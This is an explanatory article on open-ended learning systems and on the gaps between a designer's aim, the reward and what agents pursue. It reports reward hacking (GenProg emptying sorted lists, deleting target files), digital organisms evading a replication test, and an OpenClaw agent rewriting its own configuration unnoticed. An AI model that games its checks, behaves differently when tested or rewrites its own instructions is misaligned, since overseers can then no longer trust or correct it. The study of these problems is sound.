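# Emergent behaviour and incentive gaps in open-ended learning systems

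## What is an open-ended learning system?

An open-ended learning system is a computer system that keeps producing new behaviours, designs, programs or agents instead of converging on one solution to one task. Its model is biological evolution, which has produced new forms of life for billions of years without aiming for any of them. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, have long tried to reproduce this. Machine learning researchers took up the idea later, partly because some hard problems are easier to solve by exploring widely than by searching directly for the answer. Open-endedness also makes these systems hard to control. A designer has an aim but can only implement a rule for reward or selection, which may not match that aim, and the resulting agents may pursue something different from both. How much the aim, the rule and the agents'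 goals can differ depends on how the search works.

Most open-ended systems build on one of two older techniques. In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a simulated robot acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores what it did. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it senses into its next action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates. Each candidate has a genome, which describes it, and a fitness, which scores it (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). Selection determines which candidates reproduce, usually the fitter ones, and mutation randomly changes their offspring's genomes.

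Both techniques are normally used for directed search, which optimises one fixed, stated objective. A developer writes a formula for the desired outcome, such as the share of images that a program labels correctly, and the computer adjusts the program to raise that score. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast this with open-ended search, where the developer sets up conditions from which complexity might emerge among many different products. One of their examples is Tierra, a 1991 simulation in which self-copying programs shared a computer's memory and had no goal except to survive and replicate. Parasites evolved, followed by hyperparasites, but Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, note that Tierra and similar worlds all eventually struggled to produce anything new.

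### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended for a given observer when that observer finds its artifacts both novel and learnable. The definition includes an observer because whether a system still produces anything new depends partly on who is watching. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a behaviour, a program, an environment or an agent. The observer can be a person or another program. It has a model that predicts later artifacts from those it has already seen, and a loss, which is a number that grows with the prediction error.

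Write L(t, T) for the expected loss on artifact T of an observer who has seen the artifacts up to step t and learned nothing since. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

However late an artifact comes, a still later one is harder for the frozen observer to predict. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Here the artifact stays the same and the history grows: an observer who has seen more predicts it better.

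Suppose an observer frozen at step 10 has losses of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.9 on artifacts 20, 30 and 40. The losses rise, as novelty requires. If the observer then studies everything up to step 30 and its loss on artifact 40 falls from 1.9 to 1.1, studying the twenty extra artifacts improved its prediction, as learnability requires. Three losses are not enough to prove that a system is open-ended, because both conditions apply to all times. The novelty condition would fail if the observer frozen at step 10 had a loss of 1.9 or less on every artifact after number 40.

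A learner that has converged fails the novelty condition. Once its policy stops changing, artifact 40 is the same as artifact 30, so the frozen observer has the same loss on both, and no later artifact is harder to predict. A television showing steady static also eventually fails on novelty, because every frame comes from one distribution. Hughes and colleagues count the static as learnable, since the observer's model comes ever closer to that distribution, but after that only randomness remains, which the expectation averages out. A television that is switched every so often to a channel with an arbitrary new distribution fails on learnability instead. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not lower the loss.

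Taken literally, learnability is a strict condition, because every additional artifact must lower the expected loss on all later ones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full and they have forgotten the definition of a derivative, the article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow, and learnability fails. They suggest a more practical version in which a longer history only has to be likely to lower the loss.

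Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go and other board games by playing against itself. An oracle that already knew the optimal strategy for Go would never find AlphaZero's policies novel, while an average player would eventually stop learning from them. To prevent an observer from rigging the result, Hughes and colleagues require it to fix its loss before it knows anything about the system. They also treat human observers as the most important for safety, because people cannot give informed oversight of artifacts they no longer understand.

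A system can meet the definition without covering its whole search space. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and that even amateurs can learn, so a system can surprise experts for a long time and still have simple weaknesses. A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on tasks from a space of 25 billion variants, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended. They judge particular systems by arguing from published training results, although they also propose ways to measure open-endedness, including human ratings and a predictive model that learns as the system produces artifacts.

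### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley started from a weakness of directed search called deception, in which a score that measures closeness to the goal may not reward the steps that lead there. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to start by pushing them together to escape. Similarly, rewarding a two-legged robot for distance may favour robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is probably not a step towards walking. Lehman and Stanley call the useful intermediate states stepping stones, and these become harder to identify in advance as the goal becomes more ambitious.

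Novelty search leaves the goal out of the selection rule and rewards difference instead:

1. The developer decides how to describe a behaviour, for example by the point where a robot ends up, and how to measure the distance between two behaviours.
2. The program runs each new candidate and computes its novelty, which is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ). The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier behaviours.
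3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the candidate enters the archive permanently.
4. The most novel candidates reproduce with mutations, and the cycle starts again.

With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 7 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 4, while one that stops 1 unit from each of its three nearest neighbours has a novelty of 1. If there is a task, the program checks whether any candidate has solved it, but only to determine when to stop.

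The archive distinguishes this method from random wandering because it lowers the value of repeating earlier behaviours. Once the archive holds a few ways of falling over, a robot can gain novelty only by staying upright for longer. There are also far fewer distinct behaviours than genomes, since many different networks bring a robot to the same spot. Lehman and Stanley combined the method with an algorithm that starts from small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to come before complex ones.

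Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. The directed version selected robots by how near the goal they finished, which drew the search into the dead ends. Novelty search found successful navigators in significantly fewer trials, and in a separate test it produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further. The result depends on a good description of behaviour, and in a maze the end position is an obvious one. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that in a later check of another setting, the number of neighbours, 15 again gave the best results on the medium and hard mazes. The mazes were designed to be deceptive, however, and Lehman and Stanley do not regard the method as a panacea. Mouret and Clune add that it works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

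### MAP-Elites

Pure novelty search can reward a new way of falling as much as a new way of walking. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) also selects for quality, by keeping the best artifact of each kind. The developer chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. These features form a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on.

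The program first generates random designs, tests them, sorts them into cells and keeps only the fastest in each. It then repeatedly picks a random occupied cell, makes a mutated copy of the robot there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. If the cell for that height and weight is empty or holds a slower robot, the program puts the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy. Suppose a tall robot that runs at 2.0 metres per second has a short offspring that runs at only 1.2. Directed search would probably drop the offspring. MAP-Elites keeps it if the fastest short robot so far runs at 0.9, and a later descendant may be tall again and faster than its ancestor.

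In MAP-Elites, the archive is the population itself, and all further search starts from it. Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on neural networks and on simulated and real soft robots. They reported that it returned a whole collection of designs, and that its single best design was often better than those found by the leading algorithms of its day. They published these results as a preliminary draft and said they would redo all the experiments before the final version. Some cells in the archive may stay empty, either because no such robot is physically possible or because the search never finds one.

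### POET

Novelty search and MAP-Elites diversify the solutions but keep the developer's environment fixed, which limits what they can find in the long run. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) therefore evolves the environments together with the agents. The agents are simulated two-legged robots on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A robot earns reward for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting its body and for motor effort. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

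POET begins with one flat course and one untrained agent, and then carries out three operations over and over.

- It creates new courses. Any course whose agent scores 200 or more can have offspring, which are copies with, for example, wider gaps or higher stumps. The program tries out an agent on each of them and rejects those with scores below 50, as too hard, or above 300, as too easy. Among the rest it gives priority to courses unlike the ones it already has. When the list of active courses is full, the oldest drop out.
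- It trains every agent on its own course. The method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 random variations of the agent's network at each step and shifts the network towards those that score better.
- It transfers agents. At intervals the program tests agents from other courses, and if a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor takes the resident's place.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this detour was necessary by training new agents directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. They ran the same optimiser five times per course, for up to 16,000 steps. The best direct scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below 230. The agents had learned to walk forward and then stand still in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. One lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time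 ran out. POET's agents crossed the same courses under the same reward formula, so an agent's final behaviour can depend on the route of the search as well as on the reward.

The comparison somewhat favours POET, since the courses were chosen from those POET had solved. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this with a second control, which trained on gradually harder versions leading up to the same courses, but it also failed on many of them. They attribute the difference to transfer, which let POET replace an agent stuck on one course with an agent that had learned skills on another.

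A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), nevertheless describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity and optimisation. The courses also vary in only five features of the terrain (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness), each up to a maximum, such as nine steps to a staircase. Hughes and colleagues accept POET as open-ended for a human observer, but expect it to level off once its agents can solve every terrain the encoding allows.

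### From static models to open-ended agents

Newer work replaces small simulated worlds with foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad collections of text, images or other data and then adapt to many uses. A foundation model can generate variations on an existing program and estimate which ones people would find interesting. Earlier open-ended systems had no general way of doing either. On its own, such a model is not open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, because it learns from a fixed dataset and an observer who can model that dataset eventually stops being surprised by its output. It may still seem open-ended to people because the data cover far more than anyone can remember. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on new data and the model's ability to respond to its current context both weaken their argument.

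*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and places current AI systems on a continuum. It runs from static models to language models with a lasting memory, then self-evolving agents, and finally fully open-ended agents. Self-evolving agents change their own model, memory, tools or workflow based on experience.

A system's position on this line depends on how much of its experience lasts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model together with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. During a task, the agent also builds up a temporary state, such as a plan or a conversation history, which normally disappears afterwards. The paper defines self-improvement as a durable change to the model or the scaffold that results from the agent's own activity. Changes to the model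 are slow and expensive and affect everything the agent does. Changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to undo, but they go beyond ordinary reinforcement learning because an agent that adds a tool changes the set of actions its policy can choose from. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, changes its scaffold by adding skills to a library once it has verified them. It reuses these skills later, while the underlying language model stays the same.

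A self-evolving agent is not necessarily open-ended. It might revise its prompts until its scores stop rising and then produce nothing new. Some research systems go further. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its earlier versions.

Most systems in use in 2026 lie in the middle of the range. Ren and colleagues report that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed products, while Sheth and colleagues write that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed. Sheth and colleagues see early signs of the same dynamics in agents already in use, and warn that a safety evaluation may stop being valid as an agent keeps changing. For example, users of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that can do tasks such as managing an email inbox, can install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let the agent modify its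 own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user first.

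## How do the designer's aim, the search's incentives and the agents' incentives differ?

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three aims that an open-ended search can involve. The ideal objective is what the designer wants from the system, such as a solution to a practical problem, a better understanding of open-endedness or, most ambitiously, artificial general intelligence. It includes safety even if nobody writes that down, because people who want a useful machine presumably also want it to do no harm. The explicit incentives are the reward or selection rule that the designer implements to drive the search. The agent incentives are what the agents in effect pursue, once the search has produced agents that can learn for themselves.

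The designer directly controls only the explicit incentives, so two gaps can open. The specification gap is the difference between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. The agent-incentive gap is the difference between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that matching an agent's values to human ones is harder than it first looks. Designers seem to have complete control over the agent's incentives, but nobody knows how to put everything people care about into a fitness function, including moral intuitions, common sense and cultural norms. Even a perfect fitness function would not determine what the agents pursue, because it only scores what they do.

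### A worked example

In a hypothetical simulated world, agents look for food. The designer wants healthy agents and expects healthy agents to reproduce more, so the program selects by number of offspring. Each agent inherits its parent's taste in food, with occasional mutations. Agents can detect sweetness when they choose a meal, but they cannot predict how the meal will affect their number of offspring. Each agent eats ten items in its life, all of the available kind it likes best.

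| Food | Sweetness | Offspring after ten items | Health after ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Fruit | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Nectar | 9 | 1 | −20 |
| Oily seeds | 0 | 6 | −10 |

At first the world contains only leaves and fruit. Agents with a taste for sweetness eat fruit and have four offspring each, while agents that prefer leaves have two. If one agent in a hundred starts with a taste for sweetness, the ratio of fruit eaters to leaf eaters doubles every generation, from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven generations. Eventually nearly all agents eat fruit and have a health of 30, although eating leaves would have given them 40.

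The specification gap accounts for the missing 10 points, because the food that is best for offspring is not the food that is best for health. The agent-incentive gap has no effect yet. The agents pursue sweetness and the program counts offspring, but fruit scores well on both, so nobody could tell from watching the agents eat which of the two they were pursuing.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar hypothetical case. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically in these mazes. They behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

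Now add nectar to the foraging world. The agents switch to it because it is sweeter than fruit, and they end up with one offspring each and a health of −20. If H stands for the health that a diet produces, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

H(best for health) − H(what agents eat) = [H(best for health) − H(best for offspring)] + [H(best for offspring) − H(what agents eat)]

Before the nectar arrived, the two gaps added up to 40 − 30 = 10 points. Afterwards they add up to 40 − (−20) = 60 points. The specification gap is still 10 points, but the agent-incentive gap has grown from 0 to 50.

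If the designer has stopped the search and put the agents to use, the agents keep eating nectar. If the search continues, mutants that ignore nectar and eat fruit leave four offspring for every one left by a nectar eater. Starting as one in a hundred agents, these mutants become a majority after four generations. Health then recovers to 30 but no further, because the program still counts offspring.

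### When the gaps offset each other

The agent-incentive gap can also help the designer. Suppose the new food is oily seeds instead of nectar. The seeds are not sweet, so the agents ignore them and keep eating fruit, which gives them a health of 30. Agents that pursued offspring directly would eat the seeds, which give six offspring but a health of −10. The same formula becomes 40 − 30 = 50 + (−40). The specification gap has grown to 50 points, but the agents' taste for sweetness happens to cancel 40 of them.

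Closing only the agent-incentive gap would therefore lower health from 30 to −10, and continued selection would have this effect. Mutants that like seeds leave six offspring while fruit eaters leave four, so the ratio of mutants to fruit eaters grows by half every generation. If the mutants start as one in a hundred agents, they become a majority after twelve generations. Early on, a designer who checks the agents' health finds no new cause for concern, even though the selection rule already favours a harmful diet. To avoid the decline, the designer would have to correct the rule before the agents' tastes came to match it more closely.

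Errors within one agent can offset each other too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans well and scores highly in training. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it stops cleaning. They call this suboptimality alignment, because the robot behaves as intended only while its reasoning is flawed. Testing its behaviour before it learned the truth would not have revealed a problem.

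### Outer and inner alignment

Ecoffet and colleagues adapted their three levels from earlier work, including that of Hubinger and colleagues, who call the training process the base optimizer and the criterion by which it selects systems the base objective. If a selected system itself searches through possible plans or actions for the best one, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to the programmers' intentions, which is the same as closing the specification gap. Inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, which is roughly the same as closing the agent-incentive gap.

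Two formulas summarise how the objectives are related. Here θ stands for the system's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, π_θ for the policy that they produce, and E for the expected value:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the upper formula, training chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the lower one, the policy is the one that scores best on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the upper formula, so training affects it only through the behaviour it produces. In the foraging world, θ corresponds to the inherited taste, O_base to the number of offspring and O_mesa to sweetness. If the world contains only red fruit and leaves that are not red, a taste for red skin would give the same four offspring as a taste for sweetness. The formulas assume that the agent finds the best policy for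 its objective, but a real agent may not.

Inner alignment applies to fewer systems than the agent-incentive gap because it concerns only mesa-optimizers, which represent an objective internally and search for whatever scores well on it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not optimise for anything. A simple foraging agent that turns towards the sweetest smell also has no mesa-objective, but in effect it pursues sweetness.

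The behavioural objective, the goal that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover, is a closer match for agent incentives. But even a brick has a behavioural objective if "do exactly what this brick does" counts as a goal. Naming an agent's incentives is therefore useful only if it helps predict what the agent will do in new situations.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

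Ecoffet and colleagues also drew on a scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, which divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The scheme appeared in the opening post of DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Ecoffet and colleagues link specification problems to the difference between the ideal objective and the results of optimising the explicit incentives. When an agent's incentives stop making sense in a changed environment, they class this as a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand and control an agent, for example whether it is indifferent to being turned off.

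In the foraging world, eating fruit instead of leaves is a specification problem and eating nectar is a robustness problem. The assurance question is whether the designer could have discovered the taste for sweetness before the nectar arrived.

The DeepMind essay quoted in MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* draws different distinctions, between a system's wish, design and behaviour. It counts any mismatch between wish and behaviour as a specification problem. Eating nectar would also be a specification problem under this definition, because the designer wished for health.

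Robustness problems do not always involve agent incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it never encountered one in training and does not know that vases are fragile. Its goal may be sound. Lehman adds that a search with the correct objective can still get stuck on a poor solution that beats all similar ones. The robots that stood still in front of obstacles in POET's control experiment may have been such solutions, so their behaviour is not evidence that they had developed a goal of their own.

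Either gap can also produce similar behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues note that a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it collects might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt over and over. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that was rewarded for clean floors in training, but scatters the dust it has just swept up so that it can sweep again.

The vacuum cleaner's trick earns it more reward, so the designer needs to change the reward. The sweeping robot's trick makes the floor dirty, which would lower its reward. Its reward was right, but the robot learned to pursue sweeping instead of cleanliness. Checking how the unwanted behaviour affects the reward can therefore help to show whether the problem is in the reward or in the goal the agent learned. Correcting the reward does not change the behaviour of an agent that has finished training, since its actions no longer depend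 on the reward.

### Indirectness

The specification gap is harder to assess in open-ended search because of what Ecoffet and colleagues call indirectness. In directed search, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the designer's aim directly. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about which pressures will eventually produce what the designer wants. A designer who hopes for intelligence might select only for survival and reproduction, without rewarding intelligence itself, because that was enough in biological evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy or an organisation that funds research.

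A direct translation can still be wrong. Lehman gives the example of a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Its accuracy is only a proxy for the lender's ultimate goal of allocating loans efficiently while respecting legal and moral norms. But accuracy measures something close to the desired quality in every candidate, so the lender can compare the scores with its own judgement early.

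An indirect incentive allows no such comparison. Suppose the designer of the foraging world wants agents that plan ahead. In a directed search, the designer would give them planning problems and reward the solutions. In an open-ended search, the designer might add long winters and keep selecting agents by their number of offspring, guessing that winters favour agents that store food and that storing food favours planning. The agents might instead evolve to sleep through the winter. They would satisfy the selection rule by leaving plenty of offspring, but they would not plan. The designer could discover this only by examining the agents, and even then would not know whether the guess was wrong or planning needed more time to evolve.

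Several of the systems described earlier combine direct and indirect incentives. POET's reward for moving forward is direct, while its rule favouring unfamiliar courses is indirect. MAP-Elites combines a direct measure of performance with an indirect rule that keeps weak performers if they are of a rare kind. Novelty search is the most indirect of the three because its selection rule leaves out the goal.

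Ecoffet and colleagues expect indirect incentives to be harder to control, so they think safety may be more difficult in open-ended search than in directed search. They present no experiment comparing the two, and they consider the evidence inconclusive on whether open-ended systems can be controlled.

### Three meanings of "incentive"

Researchers use "incentive" to mean selection pressure, reward or a property of causal diagrams. Selection pressure is a difference in reproductive success between variants. It acts on a population over generations, and no individual has to detect it. Reward changes a single agent's policy during training.

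The foraging agents above have only inherited tastes, so they are under selection pressure but receive no reward. They would have both if they inherited sweetness as a reward and could learn from it during their lives. A reward is an explicit incentive if the designers wrote it, as they did POET's reward formula, and part of the agent incentives if it evolved inside the agents.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to define incentives mathematically. Such a diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, for its utility, which is the quantity to maximise, and for other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means of changing its utility. In a given situation, this requires that for some decision d, every optimal policy satisfies

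E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

U is the utility when the agent follows the policy. U_{X_d} is the utility if X alone took the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same.

Their example is a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. A post can attract clicks directly, but it can also change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. To use invented numbers, suppose the best choice is a political post that gets 8 clicks per 100 views, but would get only 5 if users held the opinions that an apolitical post would have left them with. The extra 3 clicks come from the political post's effect on opinions, so the system has an incentive to influence them.

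In the diagram, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Whether the incentive is present depends on the specific probabilities and utilities. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path through opinions by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the user's opinions has no effect on the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before earlier posts influenced their opinions.

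In the foraging world, the choice of food affects both sweetness and health. If the agent's utility is sweetness, no arrow leads from health to utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on health. Switching from fruit to nectar lowers its health by 50 points as a side effect. If the utility were the number of offspring, and health affected reproduction, a path would lead from health to utility and the agent might have a reason to look after its health.

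Everitt and colleagues distinguish an incentive to control a variable from two related ideas. The first is value of control, which a variable has if the agent would benefit from setting it, whether or not it can. A foraging agent would benefit from sweeter fruit, but its choice of food does not change how sweet the fruit is. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that this should not count as an incentive to control, because incentives are meant to predict behaviour and so should apply only to variables the agent can influence. The second is a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in the variable, as a safe system should when someone presses its shutdown button.

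These diagrams describe what a policy would do if it were optimal for the stated utility. If that utility is the designer's reward, they can reveal a flaw in the explicit incentives before training begins, but they cannot show that the trained agents pursue something else. They also require known causal relationships and do not measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in the diagrams. This is a serious limitation for open-ended systems, where a new food or tool can add a new causal path.

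### Do open-ended systems have a fixed objective?

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicitly specified objective. So they think alignment can no longer mean matching a policy to a predefined reward, and has to deal with how the whole process encodes and changes values. Their first claim, if taken literally, would mean there are no explicit incentives to compare with the designer's aim or the agents' behaviour.

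Yet the same paper focuses on systems that explicitly optimise for novelty. It also warns that designers may encode their values incorrectly in the open-ended process, which is a specification gap. Any implemented search needs something that determines which candidates survive. Even in Tierra, where programs had no task to perform, the rules for copying and sharing memory affected which programs persisted.

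Novelty search uses a fixed formula throughout a run, but the behaviours it favours change as the archive grows. In the earlier example, a robot had a novelty of 4 with k = 3. If three robots that stopped 1 unit from its end point later enter the archive, another robot that stops at the same end point has a novelty of at most 1 and is less likely to reproduce.

The objective is therefore fixed and explicit, but the way it ranks behaviours can change, which makes prediction harder. Sheth and colleagues point out that a fixed reward at least gives a reason to expect high-reward behaviour more often than low-reward behaviour, and that open-ended systems lack such a stable guide.

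Their claim is stronger when the rule itself changes, though this depends largely on who changes it. If the foraging program counted offspring for 100 generations and health for the next 100, the designer could still work out in advance which foods each period would favour. The designer could not do this if the agents could alter the rule in unplanned ways.

Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The agent had changed instructions that were supposed to guide it, though it had not rewritten a selection rule.

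Suppose the agents in the nectar world went further and made the program select for sweetness instead of offspring. Fruit eaters would lose their advantage, so the recovery that took four generations under the old rule would not happen. The agent-incentive gap would be zero, since the agents would favour sweetness and the rule would select for it. Health would still be −20, and the specification gap would now account for the entire 60-point shortfall. A designer who checked only whether the agents followed the current rule would miss this shortfall.

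## How does a search satisfy its explicit incentives without serving the designer's aim?

The foraging world had only four foods, so its designer could work out in advance which diet the selection rule would favour. A real search may try thousands or millions of candidates, and some may score well for reasons the designer never thought of. Researchers call it reward hacking, or sometimes objective hacking, when a candidate scores well on the implemented measure but defeats the measure's purpose. Reward hacking is the most direct evidence of a specification gap, and it becomes more likely as the search gets broader.

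### Why broad search finds loopholes

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the measure, and that the candidates are independent of one another. The probability that at least one of n candidates exploits the flaw is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, a set of 80 candidates has a 0.8% chance of including at least one. The chance reaches 50% at about 6,900 candidates, and a million candidates almost certainly include an exploit, with about 100 expected. Picking one of the million at random would still produce an exploit only once in 10,000 times. A search, however, returns the candidate with the highest score, which is an exploit if exploits score higher than legitimate solutions.

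Independence means that each candidate has the same chance of exploiting the flaw, whatever the others look like. This does not hold in an evolutionary search, because offspring resemble their parents. Eighty near-copies of one parent may all be equally far from the flaw, so testing them all is little more likely to find it than testing one. But once a candidate exploits the flaw, most of its offspring inherit the ability, and exploits soon become far more common than one in 10,000.

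An archive can also make the first exploit easier to reach. Suppose the exploit needs two successive changes, each of which turns up in one offspring in 100. A candidate produced from scratch needs both at once, so its chance is one in 10,000, as before. If the archive keeps the half-finished version and the program keeps breeding from it, the probability of completing the exploit within 80 candidates rises from 0.8% to about 19%. A directed search that keeps only improvements would discard the half-finished version unless it already scored better than its parent. Keeping such stepping stones makes open-ended search creative, but it can also lead the search to flaws in the scoring.

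The one in 10,000 figure is invented, and the real rate depends partly on what generates the candidates. Random mutations don't use any information about how the scoring works. A foundation model that writes new candidates may draw on information about how software tests usually work and on earlier results, so it could find a flaw in far fewer attempts.

### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers ran into such loopholes long before foundation models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, of evolutionary programs that surprised researchers. Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises happen. They think the most common kind is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

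In many cases, the measure left something out. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, selecting them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which converted their height into speed. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

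A similar example is GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving patches and scores each patch by the number of tests it passes. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched some target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received full marks, so the scores no longer measured the quality of any of them.

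Other exploits depended on errors in a simulation. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and landings were judged partly by low mechanical stress. The search arrived at an enormous braking force, which produced a number too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a crushing stop as a perfectly gentle one.

Of these cases, Charles Ofria's experiment most resembles a safety test. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The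 organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria responded by giving the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but the organisms, which replicated faster when they performed certain tasks, then evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Since the test took place only when a mutation occurred, an organism that passed could presumably make unmutated copies of itself without being tested again. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

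Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as playing dead, but the organisms did not need a goal or any knowledge of the test to do this. Ofria's elimination rule had become part of the selection pressure, and it favoured any organism that replicated slowly during the test and quickly elsewhere. The rule did not include his actual aim, a constant replication rate. A test that also determines which candidates survive can therefore select for candidates that behave differently when tested.

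Correcting the measure worked in some of these cases but not in others. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers eventually closed every GenProg loophole by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviours. Peter Krcah selected creatures for jumping, first by measuring the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Under this measure, some creatures grew a long pole with a heavy head, kicked themselves over and somersaulted, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air and raised their scores almost tenfold. William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got one in which all the atoms occupied the same point. After his physicist collaborators corrected their energy model, the search found another physically impossible arrangement,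 and the physicists ended the collaboration.

The same freedom also produced solutions that the researchers welcomed. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect walking styles for a six-legged robot, sorting them into cells by the share of time that each foot touched the ground. They thought the cell in which no foot ever touched the ground would be impossible to fill, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a valid answer because the purpose was to find gaits that a damaged robot could use. The search itself does not distinguish this answer from Krcah's somersaults, since both maximised a score in a way nobody had expected. Telling the success from the hack requires comparing each result with the designer's aim.

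### How opponents become part of the incentive

In these examples the search adapted to a test that the researchers built. When agents compete, they also adapt to each other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Teams of one to three hiders played against one to three seekers. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

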